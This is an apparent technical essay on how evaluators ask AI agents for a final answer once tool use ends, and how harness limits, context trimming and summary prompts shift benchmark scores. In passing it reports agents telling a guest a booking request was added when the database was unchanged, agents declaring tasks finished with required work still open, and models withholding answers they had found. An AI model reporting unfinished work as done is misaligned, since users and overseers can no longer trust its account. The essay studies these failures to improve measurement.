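# Asking an AI agent for its final answer: tool-free summary prompts and their effect on evaluation scores

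## What counts as an agent's final answer

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools, such as a web search or a command line, and read what they return. Researchers and companies evaluate agents by setting them tasks and grading the results. But an agent can work on a task for a long time, find the fact it needs, and stop without stating an answer that a grader can score. Many evaluators therefore call the model once more after tool use ends, allow it no tools, and ask for the answer. This extra call is the final-answer turn, and the text sent to the model is the summary prompt. The call's effect on a score depends first on where the grader looks for the result.

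### How a run works

On its own, a language model only writes text. For it to search the web or edit a file, a program has to send it a request, read the reply, carry out any action the reply specifies, send back the result, and repeat. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls that program the harness. Other researchers say scaffold, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses for the prompts, tools and control logic around a model.

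Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a typical case. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its loop. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The reply contains either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

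Each of these requests contains the whole history of the run, including earlier tool calls and their results, because the model has no other record of what has happened so far. To ask for a final answer, the harness sends the same history again with a new message at the end and the tools switched off. The history and the new message must fit in the model's context window, the most text it can process in one call. If the run has already filled the window, the harness must shorten the history first.

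Runs can also end before the agent has finished. Joshi's list of causes includes a step limit (about 100 in Joshi's own harness), a spending cap, a failure the harness cannot recover from, and a person pressing Stop. Unless the harness records how a run ended, a finished run and an interrupted one can look the same afterwards. Joshi's harness had a fault of this kind. When the connection closed partway through a reply, with no signal that the model had finished, the harness stored the fragment as a complete reply, so the record would not show a grader that the rest was missing.

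Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines two more terms, both from testing. The transcript is the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the messages, tool calls and tool results. The grader is the logic that scores the attempt. It may be a string comparison, a set of software tests, a second language model with marking instructions, or a person. Anthropic also separates the agent harness, which runs the loop, from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records the attempts and adds up the grades. The final-answer turn is hard to assign to either harness, because it is a model call like any other in the loop but exists for the grader.

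### Where the grader looks

A benchmark's designers must decide where the result of a run will be. It is usually in the agent's last message, the argument of a special submission tool, a file, or the state of whatever the agent was working on, such as a database or a code repository. General AgentBench uses several of these places. It combines seven existing benchmarks in one framework and keeps each benchmark's original grading method (Li, Ming and colleagues, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, 2026).

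When a question asks for a fact, the agent's last message is the natural place to look for its answer. BrowseComp, one of the seven, poses web-search questions whose answers are hard to find, and its grader compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer. Other benchmarks are stricter about form. *Era by Eon* (2026), which tests agents on facts that are hard to find in a company's internal systems, requires a small structured record with named fields and counts a run as correct only if every field matches the key. A final-answer turn can change the score. If the run stopped before the agent had written any answer, the extra call supplies one, which can raise the score from zero to one. If the agent had already answered, the new message may replace the old one, which can raise or lower the score.

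Other harnesses require the model to submit its answer through a tool. In the standard agent of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, the loop runs until the model calls a tool named submit with its answer as the argument. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* gives a practical reason for this: models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then fail to call it, so a harness that ended the run at the first reply without a tool call would stop too soon. With a submission tool, the harness can instead tell the model to continue or submit. The drawback is that the model may give its answer in plain text and never call the tool. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), 165 of 1,080 episodes ended with a plain text reply where the benchmark expected a submission, and some of those replies were final summaries of the work. A final-answer turn can still supply an answer for such a run,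 provided that the harness copies the reply into the field that the grader reads.

When the final answer is a file, the extra call usually doesn't help. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which found that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at one particular path. An agent could write a good script and still fail. Asking that agent for its final answer would produce a description of the script, perhaps even its full text, but no file at the path. The extra call also doesn't fix what *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) classes as premature termination, in which the agent announces that it will now write the file and the run ends before it does. This often happens because the harness treats the announcement as the end of the task. The agent needs another turn with its tools, because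 a turn without them can't produce the file unless the evaluator has set up the harness to save the reply as the file.

The last of the four places is the state of the environment. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine, and that its closing message does little more than signal that it has stopped. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs, therefore runs tests on the repaired code. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

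### The booking that never changed

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes such a case. A hotel guest asks a support agent for a quiet room, away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and reports that it has added the request. The transcript looks like a success, but the booking's special requests field in the database is still empty.

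ThinkingBox, Microsoft's testing framework, catches this by grading the records. Every attempt starts from the same known state, here an empty request field and an open support ticket, and the agent can change that state only through the tools the task provides. Afterwards, the test computes a hash of the resulting database, a short fingerprint of its full contents, and compares it with the hash of the correct database. The order of the agent's actions does not matter. The agent should also warn the guest that a quiet room is subject to availability. The database does not record this warning, so a second language model reads the reply and judges only whether it includes the warning, yes or no.

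If an evaluator added a final-answer turn to the failed run, the model would probably repeat its earlier claim that the request is in place. The field would stay empty and the score would correctly stay at zero. The extra call can affect only the yes-or-no question about the reply, and runs rarely fail on that question. Microsoft ran 12 models on 507 tasks, 20 times each, and sorted the failed runs by their main cause. On average, 77.5% failed because of a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover, 12.1% because of a wrong change in the records, and 2.5% because the agent never attempted a required change. Only 7.9% failed on the response itself, and a better last message would probably have fixed fewer than that, because this group includes agents that declared the matter resolved too early.

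*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, provides similar evidence. Of its 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent called the finishing tool while required work was still open. An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that it has, and prompting the agent to say so again does not strengthen that evidence.

Some graders check both what the agent did and what it said, so a last message can change the score in some runs but not others. For Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, Li and colleagues compute the score as D × A × C, where D stands for the state of the database, A for the actions the agent took and C for what it communicated. Suppose each factor is either 0 or 1. If D is 0, the score is 0 whatever the agent says. If D and A are both 1 and the agent has only failed to give the customer some required information, a last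 message could in principle raise the score from 0 to 1. The final-answer turn therefore matters for state-based tasks only in runs where the work is already done.

### A run with the evidence but no answer

The final answer is hard to define when a reply can change the score, as an invented run shows. An evaluator asks an agent what year the town of Harrow Point opened its first public library. The agent has two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening a page, and the harness allows five model calls. The grader looks for the reference answer, 1907, in the last message.

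In its first call, the model searches for the library's history. In the second, it opens a page from the town's website, which reports that residents voted to fund a library in 1904 and that it opened in 1907. Instead of answering, the model searches for a second source in its third call, and in its fourth it tries to open a newspaper archive, which fails to load. In the fifth, it requests another search, and the harness stops the run. The grader finds no year in that search query, the model's last output, and records a failure, although the page with the right year was in the transcript from the second call on.

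This is an unscorable run because it ended without an answer the grader could read, regardless of what the agent had found. The limit of five is artificially tight, but real search agents work under limits of the same kind. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let their agents search and read until they could answer or had used 100 steps.

Evaluators disagree about how to score such a run. *Era by Eon* counts a run as incorrect if it reaches a limit without an answer or if the agent declines to answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), an agent that reaches its cap of ten turns has its tools disabled and gets one more message, "Please give your final answer now." With the same model, searches and page, the Harrow Point run scores zero under the first rule and very likely scores one under the second.

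A decent argument for the zero is that knowing when to stop looking is part of answering a question. A person who had hired this agent would have paid for five calls and received no answer. The agent had found the year after two calls and used the other three on checks that produced nothing useful. An evaluator who wants to know how the agent performs with its current limits should probably keep the zero.

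When the zero goes into a table under the model's name, readers will take it to mean that the model could not find the year, which is false. Anthropic's point that a test of an agent is a test of the harness and the model together applies here, since a limit of six calls might have produced a correct answer from the same model. Real scores have also been lowered for reasons that have little to do with how well the models search. Kapoor and colleagues found two such problems with AssistantBench, a benchmark of web-research tasks. The benchmark instructs agents not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even after finding the information they needed, because they were unsure that it was sufficient. It also asks for a blank reply when an agent cannot find the answer, but the harness gave a different instruction. Models sometimes returned an explanation of why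 they were abstaining, and their measured accuracy fell because the explanation counted as an answer.

Asking an agent once more for its answer is not necessarily a neutral correction. Suppose the harness stops a run at its limit of five calls, while the model is still trying to confirm which of two dates on a town's page is right. The harness then sends a summary prompt, and the model replies with 1907. The prompt gave the model a sixth call and made it stop checking and choose a date, which it had not done in its first five. If the harness had stopped the run before the agent opened the page, the model might still have named a year, from memory or by guessing, and the grader would have given a lucky 1907 the same mark as a well-founded one.

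We need to decide whether scoring the Harrow Point run as a failure measures the model or the procedure around it. We also need to decide whether asking the model once more for its answer corrects that measurement or gives the model help that the test was meant to withhold.

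## Ending the run and counting runs with no answer

Before deciding whether to ask a stopped agent for its answer, an evaluator needs to know how many runs stopped without one, and why. In the Harrow Point example, the cause was a limit of five model calls. Other limits leave different records, and a change in how the harness manages a run's history can raise the share of runs with no answer from zero to more than a third. If the evaluator uses the final-answer turn only in runs with no answer, the turn can raise the score by at most that share.

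### What each ending leaves in the transcript

An agent can end its own run by replying without a tool call or by calling a finish tool. The transcript then ends with the agent's last message, which may be a plan or an apology instead of an answer.

In all other cases the harness ends the run, and the last entry depends on the limit. A turn limit counts model calls. When a run reaches it, the transcript usually ends with a tool call or a tool result. A run stopped by a tool-call limit ends the same way, but it can stop much sooner because some models request several searches in one turn. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents in one harness. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 sent 1.87 queries per search turn on average, and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch sent one. A limit of 100 turns would therefore allow GLM 5.1 nearly twice as many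 searches as Tongyi, while a limit of 100 tool calls would allow both the same number of calls.

A token limit caps how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model may generate, in one reply or over the whole run. It can cut a reply off mid-sentence, so the transcript may end with half an answer. When a run fills the context window, the model's provider rejects the next request, and the log ends with an error message. Everything before the error is intact, but there is no room left for a summary prompt. A time limit is the least predictable because the harness can stop the process at any point, perhaps while a web page is loading.

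*UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives a language model the end of each failed run and any error message, and has it choose the causes from a list. The instructions give phrases to look for, such as "TimeoutError" for a time limit, "Max turns reached" for a step limit and "context length exceeded" for a context overflow. They also put "rate limit due to tokens" under overflow, which looks like a mistake. A rate limit normally means that the evaluator sent the provider too much text per minute. The run's context window may be nearly empty, and the evaluator can run the task again. Another category, parsing failures, covers output that the harness could not read, for example because a field was missing, though such a run may still contain a good answer.

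### Warnings and reserved tokens

A limit does less harm if the agent is told about it in time to answer. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) studied an agent that answers analytical questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching linked concepts and data tables. The harness tells the agent its tool-call budget at the start and warns it after it has used about 80%. They varied the budget from 10 to 50 calls on two sets of questions, and counted a run as truncated if the agent used up the budget without voluntarily answering.

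With a budget of 10 calls, the agent's runs were truncated on 62 of 148 questions in the smaller set and 118 of 258 in the larger. With 30 calls, that fell to 3 and 11. Accuracy also levelled off at about 30 calls, with no measurable gain from 30 to 50. Once truncation was rare, the agent took about 11 turns per question on the smaller set and 13 on the larger, so a budget of 10 was too small for a typical question. The agent received its warning at every budget, so the study measures the effect of extra calls, not of the warning.

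The truncated runs in this study still produced answers, because the agent had to answer with whatever it had found when the budget ran out. On the larger set with a 10-call budget, reported accuracy was 63.6%, or 164 correct answers, but only 140 runs ended with a voluntary answer. At least 24 correct answers therefore came from truncated runs, and more if any voluntary answers were wrong. If truncated runs had been scored as zero, accuracy would have been at most 54.3%.

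A warning relies on the model to finish in time, but the harness can also reserve enough of the context window for one last request and reply. The published code of MiroThinker, a research agent from the company MiroMind, checks for this space after each tool result. It adds up the tokens in the last request, the last reply, the new result and the summary prompt, plus the longest reply the model may give and a margin of 1,000 tokens. If the total reaches the size of the window, the code deletes the new result and the call that requested it, then leaves the tool loop. MiroMind's evaluations used a window of 256K tokens and a maximum reply of 16,384, so the reserve takes up roughly 7% of the window. The drawback is that the deleted result may be the page with the answer.

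Other harnesses delay the problem by shortening the history. Inspect's built-in option, which UK AISI calls compaction, starts by default when the history fills 90% of the context window. It first clears the model's older reasoning, then all but the three latest tool results. If the agent has a memory tool, the harness warns the model beforehand to save what it needs. After compaction, a model may answer from its own notes because the page they came from is no longer in the history.

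### Agents that stop on their own

When a search agent fails, it usually has not reached a limit. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how runs ended for four open-weight models (models that anyone can download): GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5. They allowed each run 100 turns. Their three benchmarks were a sample of 100 questions from BrowseComp; BrowseComp-Plus, in which agents search a fixed collection of documents; and xbench-DeepSearch, another web-search test. They repeated most experiments five times. They could not use closed models because they needed to read the models' reasoning, which developers of closed models usually encrypt.

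A second model sorted the runs into four end states, based on the question, the correct answer, the submitted answer and the last stretch of reasoning. An agent gives up if it reports that it cannot solve the problem and offers no clear answer. A clear answer is uncertain if the agent admits unresolved doubts in its reasoning, and confident if the agent treats every condition in the question as met. "No answer" covers runs that hit the turn limit or the context limit. The second model judged each run five times, and the majority label counted. On 300 runs that human researchers also labelled, its labels matched theirs 98.7% of the time.

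On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 was confident and right in 32.8% of runs, and confident and wrong in 11.6%. It gave an uncertain answer in 35.8%, nearly all of them wrong, and gave up in 19.8%. None of the four models had unanswered runs on BrowseComp or xbench-DeepSearch, but on BrowseComp-Plus the no-answer rates ranged from 1.6% to 8.0%. Agents mostly stopped long before their context windows were full. A final-answer turn used only when an answer was missing would have changed nothing in these BrowseComp runs. When an agent gave up, it left a readable reply saying so, and asking again would mean pressing an agent that had already declined to answer.

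Uncertain answers are sometimes correct. On BrowseComp, 2.2% of Qwen3.5's runs ended in an uncertain answer that was right and 33.6% in one that was wrong. On BrowseComp-Plus, the figures were 12.7% and 6.4%, so an evaluator who treated uncertain answers as missing would discard many correct ones.

Xia and colleagues use the term "inconclusive search failures" for both giving up and giving an uncertain wrong answer. These were common among failed runs even on questions that the same model got right at least four times out of five, so the agent was often stopping on a question it could have solved. They also became more frequent as failed searches accumulated in the history. The researchers tried telling GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 to keep looking, with up to two such prompts per run after a failure of this kind. On BrowseComp the failure rate went from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to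 53.0% for Qwen3.5. On the other two benchmarks it changed by at most 0.2 points.

That is a very weak result, especially since the researchers used the correct answers to find the uncertain runs that had failed, which an evaluator could not fairly do in a test. They think the prompts had so little effect because the failed searches were still in the history. A summary prompt also adds an instruction to an unchanged history, but it asks for an answer rather than more searching, so it could do better or worse.

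### Fewer agents giving up, more runs with no answer

Shortening the history worked far better than prompting, but it also produced most of the unanswered runs. Xia and colleagues compared the plain agent loop (ReAct), which keeps the whole history in view, with seven ways of shortening it. In three, the agent summarises its history when it reaches a set length (32K tokens on the two web benchmarks), after every ten turns, or when half of the last ten turns show no progress. "Discard" deletes all tool results except the last once the history reaches the set length. "Keep latest" keeps the tool results of the last three turns, and a variant adds a summary. FoldAgent hands parts of the task to sub-agents that return only a summary. The table gives accuracy and the share of runs with no answer on BrowseComp for the two models in the full comparison.

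| Method | Qwen3.5: accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5: no answer (%) | GLM-4.7: accuracy (%) | GLM-4.7: no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 35.0 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 0.0 |
| Summary, by length | 46.6 | 38.0 | 49.0 | 41.6 |
| Summary, every ten turns | 46.6 | 38.4 | 44.0 | 48.8 |
| Summary, on lack of progress | 45.8 | 37.0 | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| Discard | 44.6 | 17.0 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Keep latest | 43.8 | 4.2 | 42.0 | 5.8 |
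| Keep latest, with summary | 48.2 | 17.6 | 44.6 | 12.8 |
| FoldAgent | 54.0 | 30.4 | 44.0 | 42.6 |

With length-triggered summaries, Qwen3.5's accuracy rose by 11.6 points and its no-answer rate went from zero to 38.0%. Both changes came from a fall in inconclusive failures, from 53.4% of runs to 2.4%. Of those 51 points, 38 became runs with no answer, 11.6 became correct answers and 1.4 became confident wrong ones. Qwen3.5 had largely stopped giving up, and it made 57.7 tool calls per question, up from 21.7. The summaries kept the history short, so the context window was unlikely to fill, and the 100-turn limit almost certainly cut off most of the unanswered runs.

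The length that triggers a summary barely affects accuracy but has a large effect on the number of unanswered runs. Qwen3.5 scored 45.0% with 16.0% of runs unanswered at 64K tokens, 45.2% with 26.4% unanswered at 48K, and 46.6% with 38.0% unanswered at 32K. These differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation between repeated runs at some of the settings. The settings look equal by score alone, but a final-answer turn could add up to 16 points at 64K and up to 38 at 32K.

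The other benchmarks had fewer unanswered runs. On xbench-DeepSearch, the seven methods left between 4.8% and 14.8% of Qwen3.5's runs unanswered, and between 0.8% and 21.6% of GLM-4.7's. On BrowseComp-Plus, length-triggered summaries left 24.0% of Qwen3.5's runs unanswered, and no other method left more than 1.2%. For GLM-4.7, all three kinds of summary left about a fifth of the runs unanswered, and the remaining methods left almost none. The no-answer rate therefore depends on the model, the questions and how the harness manages the history, so an evaluator cannot assume that the rate from one setup applies to another.

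### Runs that fill the context window

In Liu and Zhu's experiments, each agent kept its whole history and had 128 turns and 150 minutes for each of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, overwhelmingly because its context overflowed. The rates for the other agents were 16.5% for Kimi K2.6, 12.8% for gpt-oss-120b, 9.8% for GLM 5.1, 1.3% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 0.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Search snippets, the short extracts returned by each query, took up 85% of Tongyi's context, so the overflow came more from repeated searching than from reading long documents.

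The overflowing runs returned "No answer found." instead of an answer. The researchers classified wrong answers by their text similarity to the correct ones, and this method labeled 99.0% of Tongyi's wrong answers as misunderstandings, largely because of the placeholder. The researchers noticed and explained this, but an automatic report might have left the figure unexplained.

Tongyi's accuracy was 52.2% over all questions and 84.1% over those it answered. The higher figure overstates the agent's ability because the questions it left unanswered were harder. The other five agents scored only 10.5% to 59.0% on them, well below their usual results.

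A better estimate starts from what the unanswered runs had found. In BrowseComp-Plus, human annotators have marked the "gold" documents, whose content is enough to derive the answer. Liu and Zhu remark that Tongyi's overflowing runs had often retrieved gold already, and their percentages allow a rough count:

- Wrong and missing answers together make up 47.8% of Tongyi's runs. In 43.1% of these the agent had retrieved at least one gold document, which is 20.6% of all runs.
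- Wrong answers alone make up 9.8% of runs. The agent had retrieved gold in 61.0% of these, or 6.0% of all runs.
- The difference, 14.6% of all runs, consists of unanswered runs with gold in the record. That is about 38% of the unanswered runs.

If a final-answer turn had obtained a correct answer from all of them, Tongyi would have scored about 67%. This is a generous estimate, since questions have 2.9 gold documents on average and one may not be enough. In the remaining unanswered runs, a forced answer would mostly be a guess. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, the agents without one were right only 2.2% of the time.

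### Restarting, and forcing an answer at the end

MiroThinker's harness delays the forced answer as long as possible. MiroMind's *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes an attempt that starts with only the question and gives the model up to 200 turns to search and read, or 300 on BrowseComp and two similar benchmarks. To fit these turns into the context window, the harness shows the model all of its own reasoning and tool calls but only the five latest tool results, and it truncates long results. Similar trimming let the earlier version in *MiroThinker* (2025) make up to 600 tool calls in a 256K window.

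The run ends when the model gives a valid answer. If the model reaches the turn limit or keeps failing to put its answer in the required format, the harness discards the attempt and restarts from the question, up to five times. The harness requires an answer at the turn limit only on the last attempt. If that also fails, it returns the best answer it can extract from earlier in that attempt.

In the published code, the harness stores every answer that the model writes in the required format during a run and falls back on the most recent one, so "best" seems to mean latest. The harness doesn't use a stored answer while retries remain, because accepting one would count as success and prevent the next attempt. The code also includes a step that conflicts with the clean restart described in the report. In this step, the model writes a short account of why the attempt failed, and the harness adds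 it to the question for the next attempt. Attempts that pass on such notes are no longer independent, and anyone reproducing a score would need to know whether this step was on.

MiroMind argues for starting afresh because long failed attempts fill up with stale material, which fits what Xia and colleagues found about failed searches. But restarts can use a lot of compute, since six attempts of 300 turns allow 1,800 turns for one BrowseComp question, compared with 100 in Xia's experiments. A restart also discards whatever the attempt had found, so if a run retrieved the right page early and then went off track, the next attempt has to find it again. MiroThinker-1.7's 74.0% on BrowseComp reflects the model's restarts and forced final answer, so it is not comparable with a score from single attempts that may end without an answer.

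*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses far smaller budgets of 5, 10 or 20 tool calls and 1,000 to 8,000 output tokens. Its method, Budget-Aware Value Tree Search (BAVT), follows several lines of search as branches of a tree, and the same model scores each step for progress. The harness forces an answer only if no branch has produced one and either the tool calls have run out or at most 20% of the tokens remain. It then picks the unfinished branch with the highest score and instructs the model to write a new answer from that branch without calling tools. MiroThinker instead falls back on an answer the model has already given.

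BAVT's token reserve is 20% of the budget. In the smallest setting, that is 200 tokens, less than half of the 512 that the harness otherwise allows for a reply. This is plenty for a one-line answer, but not if the model reasons at length first.

It is hard to tell how much the forced answer contributes to BAVT's results. With five tool calls and the model gpt-oss-20b, BAVT matched the reference answer exactly on 33.8% of questions, averaged over four benchmarks. The baseline, which runs the agent repeatedly within the same budget and takes a majority vote, scored 19.4%. That vote excludes any run that exhausts the budget before answering, so part of the gap may come from BAVT's final request for an answer, which the baseline lacks. Li and colleagues tested the tree, the step scores and the budget-aware choice of branch by adding them one at a time, but did not test the forced answer separately.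 Giving the baseline the same final request would have shown how much of the gap it explains.

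## Writing the summary prompt and switching off tools

The final-answer turn is a single model call, but it can go wrong in three ways. The saved history may end with a search call that the harness never ran. The model may respond to the request for an answer with another search call. If it does answer, its reply can overwrite a better answer from earlier in the run. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by making a few choices before the first run.

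### The steps on the Harrow Point run

In the invented Harrow Point run, the agent had found the right year, 1907, but had not stated it when the harness stopped the run. To get an answer from this run, the harness takes these steps:

1. It checks whether the run needs a final-answer turn. This one does, because it reached its limit and the agent's last message is a search query.
2. It repairs the dangling tool call, which is the search request with no result after it. Many model APIs reject a history that contains one. The harness can delete the request or add a result explaining that the search did not run.
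3. It chooses how much of the history to show the model. This transcript is short enough to send whole.
4. It adds the summary prompt as a new user message at the end.
5. It disables the tools for this request.
6. It calls the model once.
7. It saves the reply in a field of its own, along with the prompt and the history that it sent. If the agent had already given an answer, that answer stays where it was.

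Deleting the dangling call is simple, but it removes whatever the model wrote alongside the call. In the Harrow Point run, that might be a remark that the town's page lists 1907 and that a second source would help. Adding a result keeps the remark. The added result should state that the run had reached its limit, because models can misread error messages. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on MiroMind's general agent framework, describes an agent that left out a closing tag in a tool call while counting the revisions of a Wikipedia page. The tool returned a format error. The agent took this for a problem with the page's records, stopped searching and answered 13. The revisions it had listed added up to 22, and the right answer was 60.

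A harness that shortens the history can create dangling calls if it drops a result but keeps the request. DeerFlow, another agent framework, avoids this by keeping each request and its result together when it summarises old messages.

The reply's token limit needs to leave enough room for any reasoning before the answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the question-answering agents could write up to 8,000 tokens per reply, or 24,000 in reasoning configurations. If a reply still reaches the limit, the harness can let the model finish it. MiroThinker's harness raises the limit by 10% and has the model continue from where the text broke off, according to fatflowers, a blogger who has published a guide to the code.

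Checks from the main loop can cause problems in the final-answer turn. According to fatflowers, MiroThinker's loop treats a reply that opens with a phrase like "I cannot" as a refusal, discards it and has the model try again, up to five times in a row. If an evaluator left such a check on, a model that honestly replied "I cannot determine the year" would have to try again, and might name a year just because the harness kept rejecting that reply.

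### Why the answer gets its own turn

The simplest reason to forbid tools is to make sure the run ends. If the model can still search, it may respond to the summary prompt with another search, and the harness will still have no final answer after the run has reached its limit.

The ban also keeps the tool budget equal. If two models each had five calls to look for the year, neither gets a sixth. But if only one of them needed the extra turn, that model gets more budget for writing and thinking. Papers also differ in whether their turn limits include the final answer. The ten-turn cap in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* excludes it. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, includes it in a limit of 20 turns. If a run reaches that limit without a valid report, tool use stops and the model completes the report from the question and what it has collected, presumably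 in a 21st turn. Anyone comparing turn limits between papers needs to know whether they include this last call.

A separate turn is also a convenient place to ask every model for the same answer format. An agent that stops by itself may write three paragraphs and give the answer in the second. A summary prompt can ask for the answer on a single line at the end, which makes grading easier and reduces the chance that a model loses points for its style.

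The reason I find most persuasive for using a separate turn is that it lets evaluators distinguish a failure to find evidence from a failure to state an answer, which is hard to see in a single score.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research*, use separate agents for searching and answering. The first searches a store of past sessions until it judges that it has enough or runs out of actions. Either way, the same last step turns its findings into a short text with sources, which the second agent works from. If the text contains the right fact but the answer is wrong, the search was not at fault. An evaluator with a saved transcript can make a similar check by keeping the search fixed and rerunning only the last call.

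Some harnesses instead let the agent decide when to answer. The system prompt in *ACM* (2026), a study of agents that manage their own context, gives the size of the context window and warns that the conversation ends immediately when the window is full, so the agent has to answer before then.

MEMENTO, an agent that answers questions about whole books, falls between the two approaches (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, *MEMENTO*, 2026). It uses a small model with a context window of about 20,000 tokens. In the simplest version, the harness clears the window when it fills up and keeps only the question and the agent's saved notes. Before the last window it allows, the harness adds the notice "This is your last chance - you must provide answer" and gives the end of the session as the deadline. The agent can then no longer save notes, but it can still search the book, so it ends without an answer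 if it searches until the window is full.

### Words, a setting or no tools at all

An evaluator can forbid tools in the text of the summary prompt. This works with every provider and leaves the rest of the request unchanged. But the model can still produce a tool call, so the harness needs a rule for handling one. It could count the run as unanswered or ask again, but the rule should be the same for every model.

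Most model APIs also have a tool-choice setting. Setting it to "none" makes the provider return text instead of a tool call, while the tool definitions stay in the request. Some servers still pass those definitions to the model, and others leave them out. If they are passed, the model gets a list of tools and a history full of searches, and nothing indicates that searching is over unless the prompt mentions it.

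The third option is to remove the definitions. *Summarize*, part of the Ruby agent library Brute, adds a summary prompt when the tool loop finishes and calls the model once more without the tool definitions. The model can no longer call a tool, but it can still write plain text that looks like a call. Some APIs also reject a request whose history refers to tools it doesn't define.

Removing tool definitions can also raise the cost. Many providers charge less for text they have just processed if the new request begins with exactly the same text. Tool definitions usually come near the beginning, so removing them can mean paying full price for a history of 100,000 tokens or more. The same problem affects summaries in general. tRPC-Agent-Go, a Go framework, normally sends the conversation to the summariser as a new, standalone request, but offers a "cache-safe" alternative for long sessions.

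For most evaluations, the best choice is probably to block tool calls with the API setting and add a sentence to the prompt telling the model that tool use has ended. Evaluators should still test this combination on each provider, because models react differently when tools are no longer available.

### What the model gets to see

The full history is the natural default because it gives the model the same information it had during the run. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 advises developers of tool-heavy applications to verify that they replay the model's earlier messages correctly. The full history may also be too long for the context window. In *Dr.Credit*, for example, a run can stop because its window of 32,768 tokens is full.

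The harness can drop the oldest material. According to OpenAI, trimming is easy to reproduce, needs no extra model call, keeps recent tool results word for word and is less likely than a summary to distort facts. But it can also remove the answer. In the Harrow Point transcript, the page with the year 1907 is the second of four tool results. If the harness kept only the last two, the model would be left with a set of search results and a newspaper archive that failed to load. It could still answer if it had written the year in its own messages, which is a good reason to keep those messages even when the tool results are dropped.

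A summary by another model keeps more of the old material but can change it. In *Self-Manager* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compresses the history when the agent is about to exceed its context window. If a summary of the Harrow Point page kept 1904, the year of the vote, but dropped 1907, the model would have little chance of answering correctly, even though the transcript would show that the agent had found the right page.

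An agent that writes its own notes doesn't need a second model to do it, but some models don't take notes. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in MEMENTO's harness on 337 questions, and it never saved a note. It scored 13.1%, compared with 56.7% when it had the whole book in its context window. The two conditions differ in other ways too, so the missing notes may explain only part of the gap. The harness adds the last-chance notice only when it has saved notes to show, so GPT-5.5 apparently never received it. A low score in a setup like this is weak evidence about how well a model can answer questions.

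Notes can also preserve a mistake. In a sample run of MEMENTO, the question is where a character named Josiah travels after his health improves. In its third note, the agent concluded that he goes to New York and that only the final answer remained. It gave that answer, which was wrong, with low confidence. The harness then took the agent back to its first note, and on the second attempt it correctly answered Paris. If a final-answer turn had shown the model only the third note, the model would almost certainly have answered New York again.

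### The same model or another one

*Dr.Credit* specifies that the model under evaluation completes its own report. Other harnesses give the job to a second model. For example, a script on Hugging Face sends the transcript to a "reformulation model". The script uses the company's smolagents library and was borrowed from Microsoft's AutoGen team. It tells the second model that its team has worked on the question, shows it the conversation and asks for a final answer. It relabels every message as a user message, so the harness doesn't have to match tool calls with their results or switch off tools. It also skips messages without text, which could remove a tool request and leave its result unexplained.

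The drawback is that the second model may work out the answer itself from the evidence. If the agent had misread the Harrow Point page and settled on 1904, a careful second model could have read the same page, replied with 1907 and earned the agent a point. If every agent in a comparison gets the same strong second model, their scores will probably move closer together, because the second model corrects some of the weaker agents' mistakes.

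A second model that sees only the agent's last message is less able to do this. Su and colleagues use OpenAI's o3 to rewrite a GPT-5 agent's final response as a short answer in the required format. o3 can still change the answer, but it cannot reread a page the agent misread. An evaluator who wants to measure one model should have that model write the answer and use another only to format it.

### A free reply or one with a fixed opening

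The harness can also write the first words of the reply and let the model continue, which developers call prefilling. MiroThinker's harness does this when it prompts the model for an account of a failed attempt. According to fatflowers, the request ends with those first words, and a server setting makes the model continue from them instead of starting a new message. The model must assign the failure to one of four categories: it ran out of steps, its tools kept failing, it followed the wrong path, or it had the right answer in the wrong format.

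An evaluator could prefill the last reply with "Final answer:", which would make the model very likely to use the right format and unlikely to attempt a tool call. But if the question were what year a library opened, the model would have to name a year at once, without first comparing candidates such as 1904 and 1907 in writing. An opening like "The library opened in" is worse, because it leaves no natural way to say that the year is unknown. Some providers do not accept prefilled replies, which rules the method out for many comparisons.

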